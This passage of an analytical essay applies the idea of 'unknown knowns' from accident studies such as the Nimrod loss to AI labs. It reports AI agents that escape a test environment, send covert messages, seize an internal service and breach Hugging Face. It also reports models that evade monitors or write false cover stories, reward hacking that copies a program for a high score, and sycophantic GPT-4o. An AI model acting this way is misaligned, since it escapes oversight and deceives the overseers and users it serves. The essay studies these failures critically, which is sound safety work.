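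QinetiQ is the best candidate for disavowal. Its staff must have known that they had not read the reports, and they signed as though they had. This resembles cynical disavowal, in which they left believing in the safety case to whoever would rely on the signature. But they would have disavowed a fact about their own work. They cannot have disavowed the danger from the duct if they had never read about it. It is also possible that they thought of the signature as a formality, or that they were being dishonest.

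Simpler explanations account for most of the rest. The Review found that BAE Systems had rushed the work and made many errors of fact and analysis. Haste seems to explain the project team's conduct better than it explains a document that took four years. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes a Ministry trying to cut its logistics costs by 20 percent while fighting in two countries. One person described the team leader's job as "awesome", and Baber said he had felt "abandoned" after a reorganization removed a level of supervision above him. A relatively junior member of the team was given much of the safety case.

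The errors that the Review emphasizes all made the aircraft look safer than it was, which poor skill and lack of time do not explain. Part of the reason is that the Review was looking for errors that had contributed to a fire. Confirmation bias probably explains the rest. The analysts had set out to show that the aircraft was safe, and Haddon-Cave calls safety cases written in this way self-fulfilling prophecies. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", so that people would start by looking for what could go wrong. Managers also judged unwelcome evidence harshly. In 1998, a review team warned that falling staff numbers and growing demands threatened the Nimrod's safety, and officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". They seem to have thought the warning was wrong, rather than accepting it and then ignoring it.

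Disavowal is therefore a weak explanation for the loss of XV230. Haddon-Cave describes something like it when he says that a safety case can become a "comfort blanket" against facing risks, which is close to what Black means by a fetish. But to apply disavowal to the Nimrod team, we would need a note or e-mail from before September 2006 in which someone who approved the aircraft admitted that the duct could set fire to leaking fuel.

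The remedy depends on whether people understood the hazard. Better information can help if they did not know about it or had misjudged it. A project manager who opened the 2004 reports would have seen many pages of unfinished entries, and a mechanic from Kinloss could have quickly corrected the leak-rate figure. But if the managers had known all this and carried on regardless, another report would have made no difference, and only someone with the power to ground the aircraft could have stopped them.

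## Safety concerns inside AI laboratories

When a hot-air duct ruptured on a second Nimrod in 2004, people treated the rupture as a one-off and did not change the safety case. OpenAI had several similar warnings within a few weeks in 2026. That July, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of its closed test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had caught models getting around their restrictions three times before, and each time the testing continued or soon resumed.

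### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The models were working as *agents*, meaning that they carried out long tasks with software tools and without a person directing each step. OpenAI wanted to know how well they could hack, so it gave them a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, along with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give this history:

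| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | During training, agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | "An internal team" |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to agents in an ExploitGym run that are exchanging messages | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | An internal software service goes down; responders find that agents had taken control of it, cut off their access and rebuild it | Security leaders, who have not heard about the messages |
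| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | The same leaders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach but does not know who was behind it | The public |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges responsibility | The public |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

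The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know that agents had been exchanging messages, although one team had seen this in late May and on-call staff had traced an alert to it eight days before. They repaired what they had found, and rebuilding the service happened to erase the messages. By 8 July, a day after testing resumed, agents were online again and had started a new exchange. The outage seems to have been what Turner called a decoy. Repairing the service dealt with the visible problem, as dealing with the slurry did at Aberfan, but the models still tended to work around their restrictions.

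The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that the company "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. A team knew this, but the people who decided to resume testing did not, so the company knew only in the sense that the Bank of New England knew about its customer's withdrawals.

Nobody has explained why the team's observation went no further. When WIRED asked, an OpenAI spokesperson said that with hindsight the company could have responded earlier, and that it was working on improvements. It is more likely that the team's members didn't recognize the danger than that they kept quiet about it. The first message, on 12 May, was an agent's request for a missing file, which hardly looks like the start of a break-in. According to The Information, several people at OpenAI said that the breach had shocked the company. OpenAI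 also notes that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety incident and security incident. A safety researcher could therefore have seen an odd habit worth studying where a security engineer might have seen an intrusion, which would be a case of structural secrecy.

The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff "determined" that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI instead uses the word "advised", which suggests that somebody had raised the question and that somebody else may have made the decision. OpenAI has not published the reasons. In a hacking test, an agent that attacks nearby systems can appear to be following instructions, so the advice may have seemed sensible. But pausing one test run would have caused little disruption compared with waiting for an outage.

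OpenAI is inconsistent about how much blame it accepts. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary published the same day it writes that they "should have".

The late-May observation met the three conditions for an unknown known. A team inside the company held it more than six weeks before the breach, it concerned a specific hazard (models getting out of a closed test environment), and the leaders who judged on 7 July that testing could resume did not have it. The on-call staff looked at the alert of 27 June and made a judgement, so it was not an unknown known for them. It had become one by 7 July, because the leaders knew about neither the messages nor the earlier judgement.

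All of this comes from OpenAI's own account. The account is more believable because it damages the company, but outsiders have not checked its most important part, the warnings of May and June. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their 91 pages therefore cover the attack in detail but not the earlier warnings.

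If the leaders had known, they would at least have had a reason to ask how the agents were behaving, as well as which weakness they had used. OpenAI already had a tool for this, *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which software reads the reasoning that a model writes down as it works and flags anything suspicious. The company used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company has since improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

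OpenAI's formal risk analysis might not have caught the problem even with better communication. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and much of the company's testing was designed to prepare for releases. European law has a similar gap, as The Next Web points out, because the duty to report serious incidents applies to models that a company has put on the market.

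Outside experts had already criticized OpenAI's safeguards in February 2026. They said the company had failed to take precautions that its own policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, required for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach the policy's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the precautions were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked independently for days, but they ran on newer models, so they do not prove that the February judgement was wrong. By late May, however, OpenAI had evidence of agents persistently working around restrictions, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone reconsidered the question in light of it.

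### Two employees' e-mails

The observations of May and June did not reach the top of the company, but another warning apparently did. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reports that, months before the breach, two employees e-mailed top executives, fearing that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. Business Standard's version of the article (2026) adds that, according to the employees, the company introduced no further security protocols. It also reports that OpenAI at first disregarded outside security researchers who had found other weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' summary of the article, OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

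The reporters saw the e-mails themselves, which makes this better evidence than memories collected after the breach. But they mostly paraphrased the e-mails, and "months before" is vague. If the employees wrote before May, they would have been warning about a general weakness in how OpenAI tested models, rather than about the models that attacked Hugging Face, which were still in training in May and June.

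That is enough for the second condition, because a lack of monitoring during tests is an identifiable hazard, and it was one of the main reasons OpenAI learned of the breach so late. The first condition also holds. The third is doubtful, because the executives had read the warning. If they weighed the risk and decided to run it, they accepted it knowingly, however unwisely. But their reported answer was about the schedule, which is no sign that anyone assessed the risk. If nobody entered the warning in a document, the people who later reviewed these tests had no way to find it, and for them it was an unknown known.

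The test that ignores the outcome fits this case fairly well. OpenAI could have run the check, since it already used its monitors elsewhere. Two employees with relevant knowledge asked for better monitoring, and the executives put the schedule first. This makes the case the closest parallel in AI to the refusal to take pictures of Columbia's wing. The main uncertainty is cost, because monitoring every test uses a lot of computing power, and OpenAI says it has had to invest significantly more in it since the breach. It is also unclear exactly what the employees asked for.

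### Tens of thousands of incidents

After the breach, OpenAI and other companies began searching their records for similar behaviour. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something outside evaluators would consider a problem. Models had, for example, tried to escape test environments or get around monitors. Mills's sources expected the total to grow.

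The total of 20,000 incidents is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes very different kinds of incident. Many attempts failed, and most are not known to have harmed anyone. Some happened in tests where staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Companies also conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even rare behaviour adds up. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5 percent of runs of a test that it could not complete in any other way. At that rate, 500,000 runs would produce 7,500 attempts, and 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs. The rate in ordinary tests is presumably lower. The total must therefore come from an enormous number of runs, or include much milder misbehaviour than attempted escapes.

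Before these reviews, most of the incidents were in records that nobody had read, like the log data that showed fluid entering the Deepwater Horizon's well. OpenAI's review of its old training data found that, in one of the training runs that produced the main model in the breach, agents probed systems they were supposed to leave alone more and more often as training went on. The share of runs with unauthorized messages stayed about the same, but the messages became more serious, and agents increasingly used them to share data. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original and received a high score.

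These trends existed in OpenAI's data before July, but nobody had worked them out. Similarly, the effect of temperature on Challenger's O-rings became clear only when someone put all the flights into one table. OpenAI already used the tools needed to read the data on other work, so by the standard of usual practice its analysts could have found the trends. But the reviewers knew what had happened at Hugging Face and designed their search to find more of it, whereas an analyst in June would have had to choose what to look for. Cheating to get a higher score would have been an obvious choice, since researchers have studied it for about ten years, but secret messages between agents would have been less obvious.

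The number of incidents may also help explain why staff did not react more strongly. If agents break minor rules every day, one more violation does not look unusual, and staff have to pick out a warning from thousands of harmless events. As with the flagged concerns in the earlier calculation, a company in this position needs checks that take little enough effort to run even when most alarms are false.

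### How fast was Anthropic's research?

OpenAI's warnings came to light because of an accident, but outside evaluators have questioned a risk analysis published by Anthropic without an accident prompting them. Anthropic regularly publishes *risk reports* that describe how its models could cause catastrophic harm and how likely it thinks such harm is. One of the hazards is that AI could speed up AI research, so that models become more powerful faster than people can make them safe.

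In its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research, but that it did not believe AI was doubling the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It still rated the risk from automated research as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, adds that the company was less sure of this rating than before, because its models now did so well on its best tests that the results were no longer very informative.

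In November METR published its own estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

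These two statements sound contradictory, but they measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, and METR compared the recent rate of progress with an earlier one. Call the earlier rate 1 and the recent rate 2. If AI is responsible for a share *s* of the increase, the recent rate without AI would have been 2 − *s*, and AI makes progress faster by a factor of

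2 / (2 − *s*)

The factor is 1.4 if AI accounts for 60 percent of the increase, 1.8 if it accounts for 90 percent, and 2 only if it accounts for all of it. These figures assume that AI gave no help in the earlier period, and any help would raise them. So METR's estimate does not by itself prove that Anthropic was wrong to put the effect below a doubling. The two assessments also cover different dates, since the August report covered the period up to 15 July and METR was assessing October.

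Anthropic had detailed internal data on how quickly its models were improving that its published analysis did not include, and METR needed access to those data to make its estimate. Readers of METR's assessment cannot check most of this evidence either, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public version of a risk analysis can then leave out the evidence that matters most.

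Smithson's advice to keep track of who is ignorant is useful here, because the missing data may be an unknown known for the public but not for Anthropic's managers. The company collected the data and may well have used them in its internal decisions. No loss has occurred, so nobody can say yet whether the data contained a warning that mattered.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the previous risk report, from February 2026, had already objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The August report discussed such a speed-up, so the concern had by then reached the analysis. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It said it based this on what it expected from future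 models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The August report contains a clearer unknown known, which Anthropic disclosed itself. Anthropic's filters are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had not noticed, so it published its February report while part of the protection was off. The evidence was in its own systems, and checking that a safeguard is switched on is a basic step in risk analysis. After discovering the gap, Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for voluntarily revealing a lot of alarming information. Such disclosure is some evidence against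 a culture of concealment, though it cannot show what a company has kept back.

### Concerns that led to a test or a decision

A list of ignored warnings is misleading unless it also includes those that were acted on. OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot" and responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's summary, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August while staff did smaller runs to see how the models behaved. In September, according to Mills, the company announced a pause in training its most capable models, and a spokesperson said that training would resume only once the company was confident that it had better safeguards.

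OpenAI says these measures were costly and delayed its research, so in this case it did not put the schedule first. The condition for resuming also put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead. But the company made these decisions after the breach, when it was under intense scrutiny, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done in the spring.

The breach also led OpenAI to check a concern raised by ExploitGym's creators, that some of the test's tasks might be impossible. In its results, OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so agents seem to have broken the rules mainly when they were stuck.

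OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task cannot be done. But its records contained the failed attempts before the breach, so it could have found out earlier which tasks no model had solved.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's researchers had warned that the company's Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI released Astra after the company's evaluations had confirmed a substantial decline in monitorability. OpenAI had included the concern in its risk analysis, so this was not an unknown known.

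### Fears about unreleased models

Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported that by November many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The report relies on more than two dozen sources, who said these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first or said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

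Two dozen sources cannot show how many of their colleagues agree, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. The companies' leaders were also probably aware of these fears. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly praised a proposal for limits on AI development, and Anthropic's alignment lead had written that the technology was moving too quickly to keep safe. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had already delayed work on a recent model to improve security.

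The three conditions separate the vague fears from the specific ones. An analyst could not log "Executives are out of touch" as a hazard. But some sources claimed that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the monitors. This is an identifiable hazard, and it matters a great deal to companies that rely on reading a model's reasoning. Such observations could become unknown knowns if they are missing from the analysis a company uses to decide whether to keep using a model internally. No accident has followed, so there is still time to ask whether they are missing.

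Employees may now be less willing to answer. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been studying why Astra was harder to monitor and was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that staff had been able to raise concerns and disagree openly until the dismissals, which made their former colleagues afraid to speak. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denies punishing the researchers for their views and says they mishandled sensitive information.

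Both sides have an interest in their version. The effect on other employees, however, depends less on the true reason than on what they believe it was. If Morrison and Milliken are right about how silence spreads, staff will draw their own conclusions from what happened to the three. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had also signed a petition in favour of "pacing", or deliberately slowing, the development of the most advanced AI. This is evidence that silence was not general before October, since people who are afraid of their employer do not usually sign petitions in such numbers.

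### Do AI companies drift like NASA?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that all of this is part of a larger pattern. They examine the loss of Challenger, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and identify four mechanisms by which organizations drift towards failure:

- *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle and shifts the burden of proof to the people who urge caution.
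- *False assurance from prior success* leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- *Structural secrecy* has the meaning that Vaughan gave it.
- *Erosion of independent oversight* occurs when regulators come to trust and depend on the companies they supervise.

They claim that AI companies have all four mechanisms at once, whereas these "appeared singly" in the earlier disasters. If they are right, a company could complete all its safety tests and reviews and still drift into a catastrophe, because the mechanisms operate through those procedures.

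The contrast with the earlier disasters is exaggerated. Barkett and colleagues find both production pressure and false assurance at NASA before Challenger, and Vaughan documented structural secrecy there in detail. Barkett and colleagues also write that in all three cases people raised concerns through the proper channels and were overruled, but they mention no such person in their account of Three Mile Island.

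A bigger problem is the choice of cases. The paper uses three disasters because each has an unusually complete record, and it acknowledges that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Yet it also concludes that AI companies are predisposed to fail, which requires some idea of how often drift leads to failure. Perrow's objection to Turner applies again. The paper cites as support a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review could equally count against the paper's conclusion, because if the mechanisms are present almost everywhere, including in airlines that fly safely for decades, finding them at an AI company is very little evidence that the company will fail.

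Their evidence about AI companies varies in quality. They support the claim that the burden of proof has shifted mostly by citing general works on AI races, some from before 2020, instead of records of actual decisions. The executives' reported answer to the two OpenAI employees would be much better evidence for the claim, and OpenAI's pause in training after the breach would be evidence against it.

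For structural secrecy, they rely mainly on safety researchers who left in public and said that their employers put products first. Public departures are a poor sample, because people who are satisfied or who leave quietly do not produce testimony. These departures also tend to show disagreement with leaders rather than structural secrecy. Jan Leike, one of the researchers they cite, was an OpenAI executive who led its alignment work and could tell the leadership what he thought, so his resignation in 2024 suggests that leaders heard his objections and disagreed. The same is true of David Robinson, who resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, so he was one of the people who produced the analysis. He objected to the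 company's method of finding problems by trial and error, which OpenAI openly describes as "iterative deployment" and which he said "guarantees periodic failures".

The best evidence of structural secrecy is that an observation made in late May never reached OpenAI's security leaders. Barkett and colleagues mention the Hugging Face breach only to show that fears about scheming models are no longer hypothetical.

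The fourth mechanism needs a different name, because independent oversight of AI companies cannot have eroded much when there was hardly any to begin with. Barkett and colleagues themselves call it "embryonic". Some recent changes have increased it. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, and Anthropic let METR examine internal data. But in both cases the company decided what the outsiders could examine or publish. The comparison with Boeing is fair to that extent, since Boeing's own employees did much of the checking for the regulator.

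The Hugging Face case only partly fits Vaughan's account of normalization of deviance. In the cycle she described at NASA, a danger signal appears, and people eventually accept the risk formally and fly again. The alert of 27 June roughly fits this pattern, because responders investigated it and advised that the test could continue. In July, however, OpenAI classed the agents' behaviour as a security incident and tried to fix the cause. It misunderstood the problem but did not decide that the problem was normal. Two episodes in ten days are also too few to show that a standard was slipping. At NASA the process took years and left a written record of each new limit.

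Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it, and that it could also reflect companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest telling the two apart by examining how AI companies revise their public safety policies. Revisions should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but if standards are slipping, they should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and make the policies more permissive.

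This would be a real test, but it would be hard to carry out. AI companies release models so often that many revisions will come soon after a rival's release by chance. If important releases happen at random, on average once every three weeks, about 49 percent of dates will fall within two weeks after one. Researchers would need many revisions to detect a link, and each company has published only a few. Revisions made after an accident are also weak evidence of learning, because nearly every organization becomes stricter after a disaster. OpenAI wrote new rules for escalating concerns after the breach, but NASA also became stricter after the Challenger disaster and still lost Columbia.

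Records from before any loss would be more informative, such as a list of every time staff asked for a delay or an extra check, with the answers they received. Unlike accident reports and resignation letters, this list would include the requests that managers granted and the worries that came to nothing. At present only the companies could compile it.

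## Reports from AI users and outside researchers

Even a complete list of employees' requests would leave out hazards that people outside the company notice first. Hugging Face, for example, noticed the July 2026 breach before OpenAI did.

A chatbot's users can also find a hazard before its developer does, partly because there are so many of them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of turning up even one. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, about 50,000 would get a dangerous answer every week at that rate.

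Users also know things that testers can't. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to resign knows whether he has savings, but a tester sees only the chatbot's encouraging answer. Some problems also develop over weeks of conversation, which tests rarely imitate. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, or standardized tests, and found that 68 percent relied on single exchanges.

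### How complaints get lost

Most chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The developer receives the same thumbs-down whether the answer was too long or told the user's brother to stop taking his medicine.

Averaging the clicks can also hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose a new version of a model flatters people. For 98 percent of users, the thumbs-up rate rises from 80 to 84 percent. The other 2 percent are in a crisis that flattery makes worse, and their rate falls from 80 to 20 percent. The overall rate still rises to 82.7 percent, so an analyst who looked only at the average would approve the new version. In practice the average might be even higher, because some people enjoy the flattery that harms them.

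A written complaint contains more information, but it usually goes to customer support. Support staff may file it under "answer quality", apologize and close the ticket without anyone who assesses risk reading it, which is another example of structural secrecy.

Many people never complain, because they assume that nobody else has seen what they saw. In a 1982 article, the sociologist Ron Westrum used the term *hidden events* for things that individuals witness but society does not know about, because the witnesses keep quiet or nobody believes them. One of his examples was child abuse. In 1946 the radiologist John Caffey described six infants with unexplained fractures and bleeding around the brain, but doctors went on accepting parents' stories of accidents. In 1962 a team of American doctors published a survey of hospitals and prosecutors that found 749 cases. Once states set up channels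 for reporting abuse, the estimated number of cases rose to 7,000 in 1967 and 500,000 in 1976. Westrum thought that experts had fallen for a *fallacy of centrality* by assuming that they would have heard if something so serious were going on.

Conversations with a chatbot are private, and the same question can get a different answer the next time. A user who sees something odd can easily attribute it to chance or a badly worded question. The developer's staff may assume that any serious problem would show up in their statistics.

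### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it put pleasing users ahead of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Staff followed users' reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday they had seen that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

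To shape a model's behaviour, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The sycophancy came partly from a signal added in the April update, which was based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up button. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

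Before the release, OpenAI had checked the update in four ways:

| Check | What it involves | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk with the model | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
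| Safety evaluations | Mostly attempts at misuse, plus questions on topics such as suicide | Nothing about sycophancy, which no release test covered |
| A/B test | A small number of users try the new version, and staff compare clicks, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI chose to release an update that had good results, even though a few people felt uneasy about it. Willison (2025) considered that decision the biggest mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's.

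The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the A/B test counted thumbs-ups, which the training had also rewarded. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on such a test even if its answers have become worse. The test also compared preferences and usage, but people who enjoy flattery may well prefer the flattering answer and use the model more.

The testers, much like NASA's engineers, had an impression, while the other side had data. Seven weeks earlier, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, had responded to a company post about its approach to safety by criticizing OpenAI for putting the burden of proof on people with concerns. According to Fortune (2025), he said the post made it seem that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on a concern.

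The people who approved the update knew about the testers' unease and weighed it, so it was not an unknown known. Their analysis did not connect the unease with sycophancy, and some of the testers were thinking more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process.

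Researchers had also published warnings. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic released tests for sycophancy in 2022. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so training a model on their preferences can make it more sycophantic. Anyone who searched the literature before using users' clicks as a reward would have found this research. By the standard of usual practice, the danger was therefore an unknown known for the April release.

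One of the published tests would have been easy to run and might have given the testers a number to compare with their impression. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention anyone asking for such a test. The decision overruled a vague worry rather than refusing a specific check, so it can't be condemned without considering its outcome.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It planned an optional "alpha" phase for some models, in which volunteers would try the model before its release and comment directly. Its first statement, published a few days after the release, had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

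The company also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed a difference had less reason to suspect that others were seeing it too. The problem still became public within days, which suggests that Westrum's idea fits some hazards better than others. People readily share examples of flattery because it is easy to recognize and often funny, but they are much less likely to post a conversation in which a chatbot has encouraged their delusions.

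Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI now listens to testers who cannot prove their point. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese report based on the New York Times article about the two employees' e-mails. OpenAI had promised this kind of decision, but like the pauses in training, it came after the Hugging Face breach, so it is equally weak evidence of a change.

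In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over GPT-4o. Their complaint alleges that the company's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If the allegation about the flags is true, OpenAI held the information in the same sense that BP and its contractors held the unread log data from the Deepwater Horizon's well, but the flags would not show that any employee knew about the conversations.

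### Security researchers who reported flaws

Several security researchers told the New York Times that OpenAI had at first disregarded their reports. According to Business Standard, they had found flaws that exposed employees' internal messages, and others that could have exposed the company's code and users' chats. Security researchers look for weaknesses on purpose and can usually demonstrate what they find, so they should have less trouble than typical users in getting a developer to listen.

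凤凰网 reports that in July 2026 researchers at Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems with the help of an Anthropic model. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* identifies them as three researchers in India. One of them said the flaw could have given him full access to OpenAI's internal Slack workspace. OpenAI at first questioned their methods, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote disparagingly about the lengths they had gone to. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

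In September the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a ChatGPT flaw that let an attacker who had already broken into a user's computer read all of the user's private chats and interact with their browser session unnoticed. Patrick Wardle, an analyst there, said the report made no progress through OpenAI's *bug bounty*, its program for rewarding people who find flaws. He then contacted Stuckey and his own friends at OpenAI, who all responded promptly and got the report to the right engineers. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle considered low for something so serious.

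OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every security report seriously and acts on vulnerabilities immediately. He thanked the Hacktron researchers and said OpenAI recognized it had to improve faster.

The Hacktron case is partly about pride. A security chief may find it even harder than the officials in Turner's inquiries did to take a warning from outsiders, because they have just broken in. Wardle's case is stronger evidence of a problem with the reporting channel. The flaw was the same throughout, but the report stalled in the official scheme and moved quickly once he used personal contacts, so a researcher without contacts at OpenAI might still be waiting.

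Two cases can't show how OpenAI treats most reports, since researchers who got a quick answer had little reason to talk to a reporter. OpenAI also eventually fixed the flaw Wardle reported. But while the report was stuck, the company had a warning that hadn't reached the engineers who could act on it.

OpenAI has since raised its top reward for exceptional critical findings to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). OpenAI also announced in November that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would help its staff test its defences. Higher rewards will probably attract more reports, but nobody dealt with the one Wardle had already sent. Unless OpenAI also adds people to read the reports, the delays could get longer.

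### An audit of 210 safety benchmarks

Developers could depend less on reports from outside if their own tests covered more hazards. The audit that Yu and colleagues published in January 2026 gives some idea of what the available tests cover. They sorted the 210 benchmarks with a version of the four-way table, according to whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it:

| Type of risk | Benchmarks | Share | Example |
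|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | 81% | Fixed prompts that tend to produce toxic text |
| Known unknowns | 33 | 16% | Automated searches for new ways around a model's restrictions |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | 2% | Failures on data unlike the data used in training |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | 1% | Open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour |

Their unknown knowns are risks that are "theoretically understood or documented in other fields" but that existing AI safety tests do not cover. For example, machine-learning researchers have known for years that models do worse on unfamiliar data, but few safety benchmarks test for it. Under this definition, the knowledge exists in one research community but not in another. The definition is broader than the three conditions used for Challenger or the Nimrod because it does not refer to any particular company, decision or accident.

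The count shows that people who build benchmarks mostly work on familiar risks, but it doesn't measure how many risks they are missing. The number of benchmarks for unknown knowns would probably stay low even if testing improved, because a risk that many teams test for is no longer considered overlooked. If 50 teams built benchmarks for unfamiliar data next year, for example, that risk would move to the first row.

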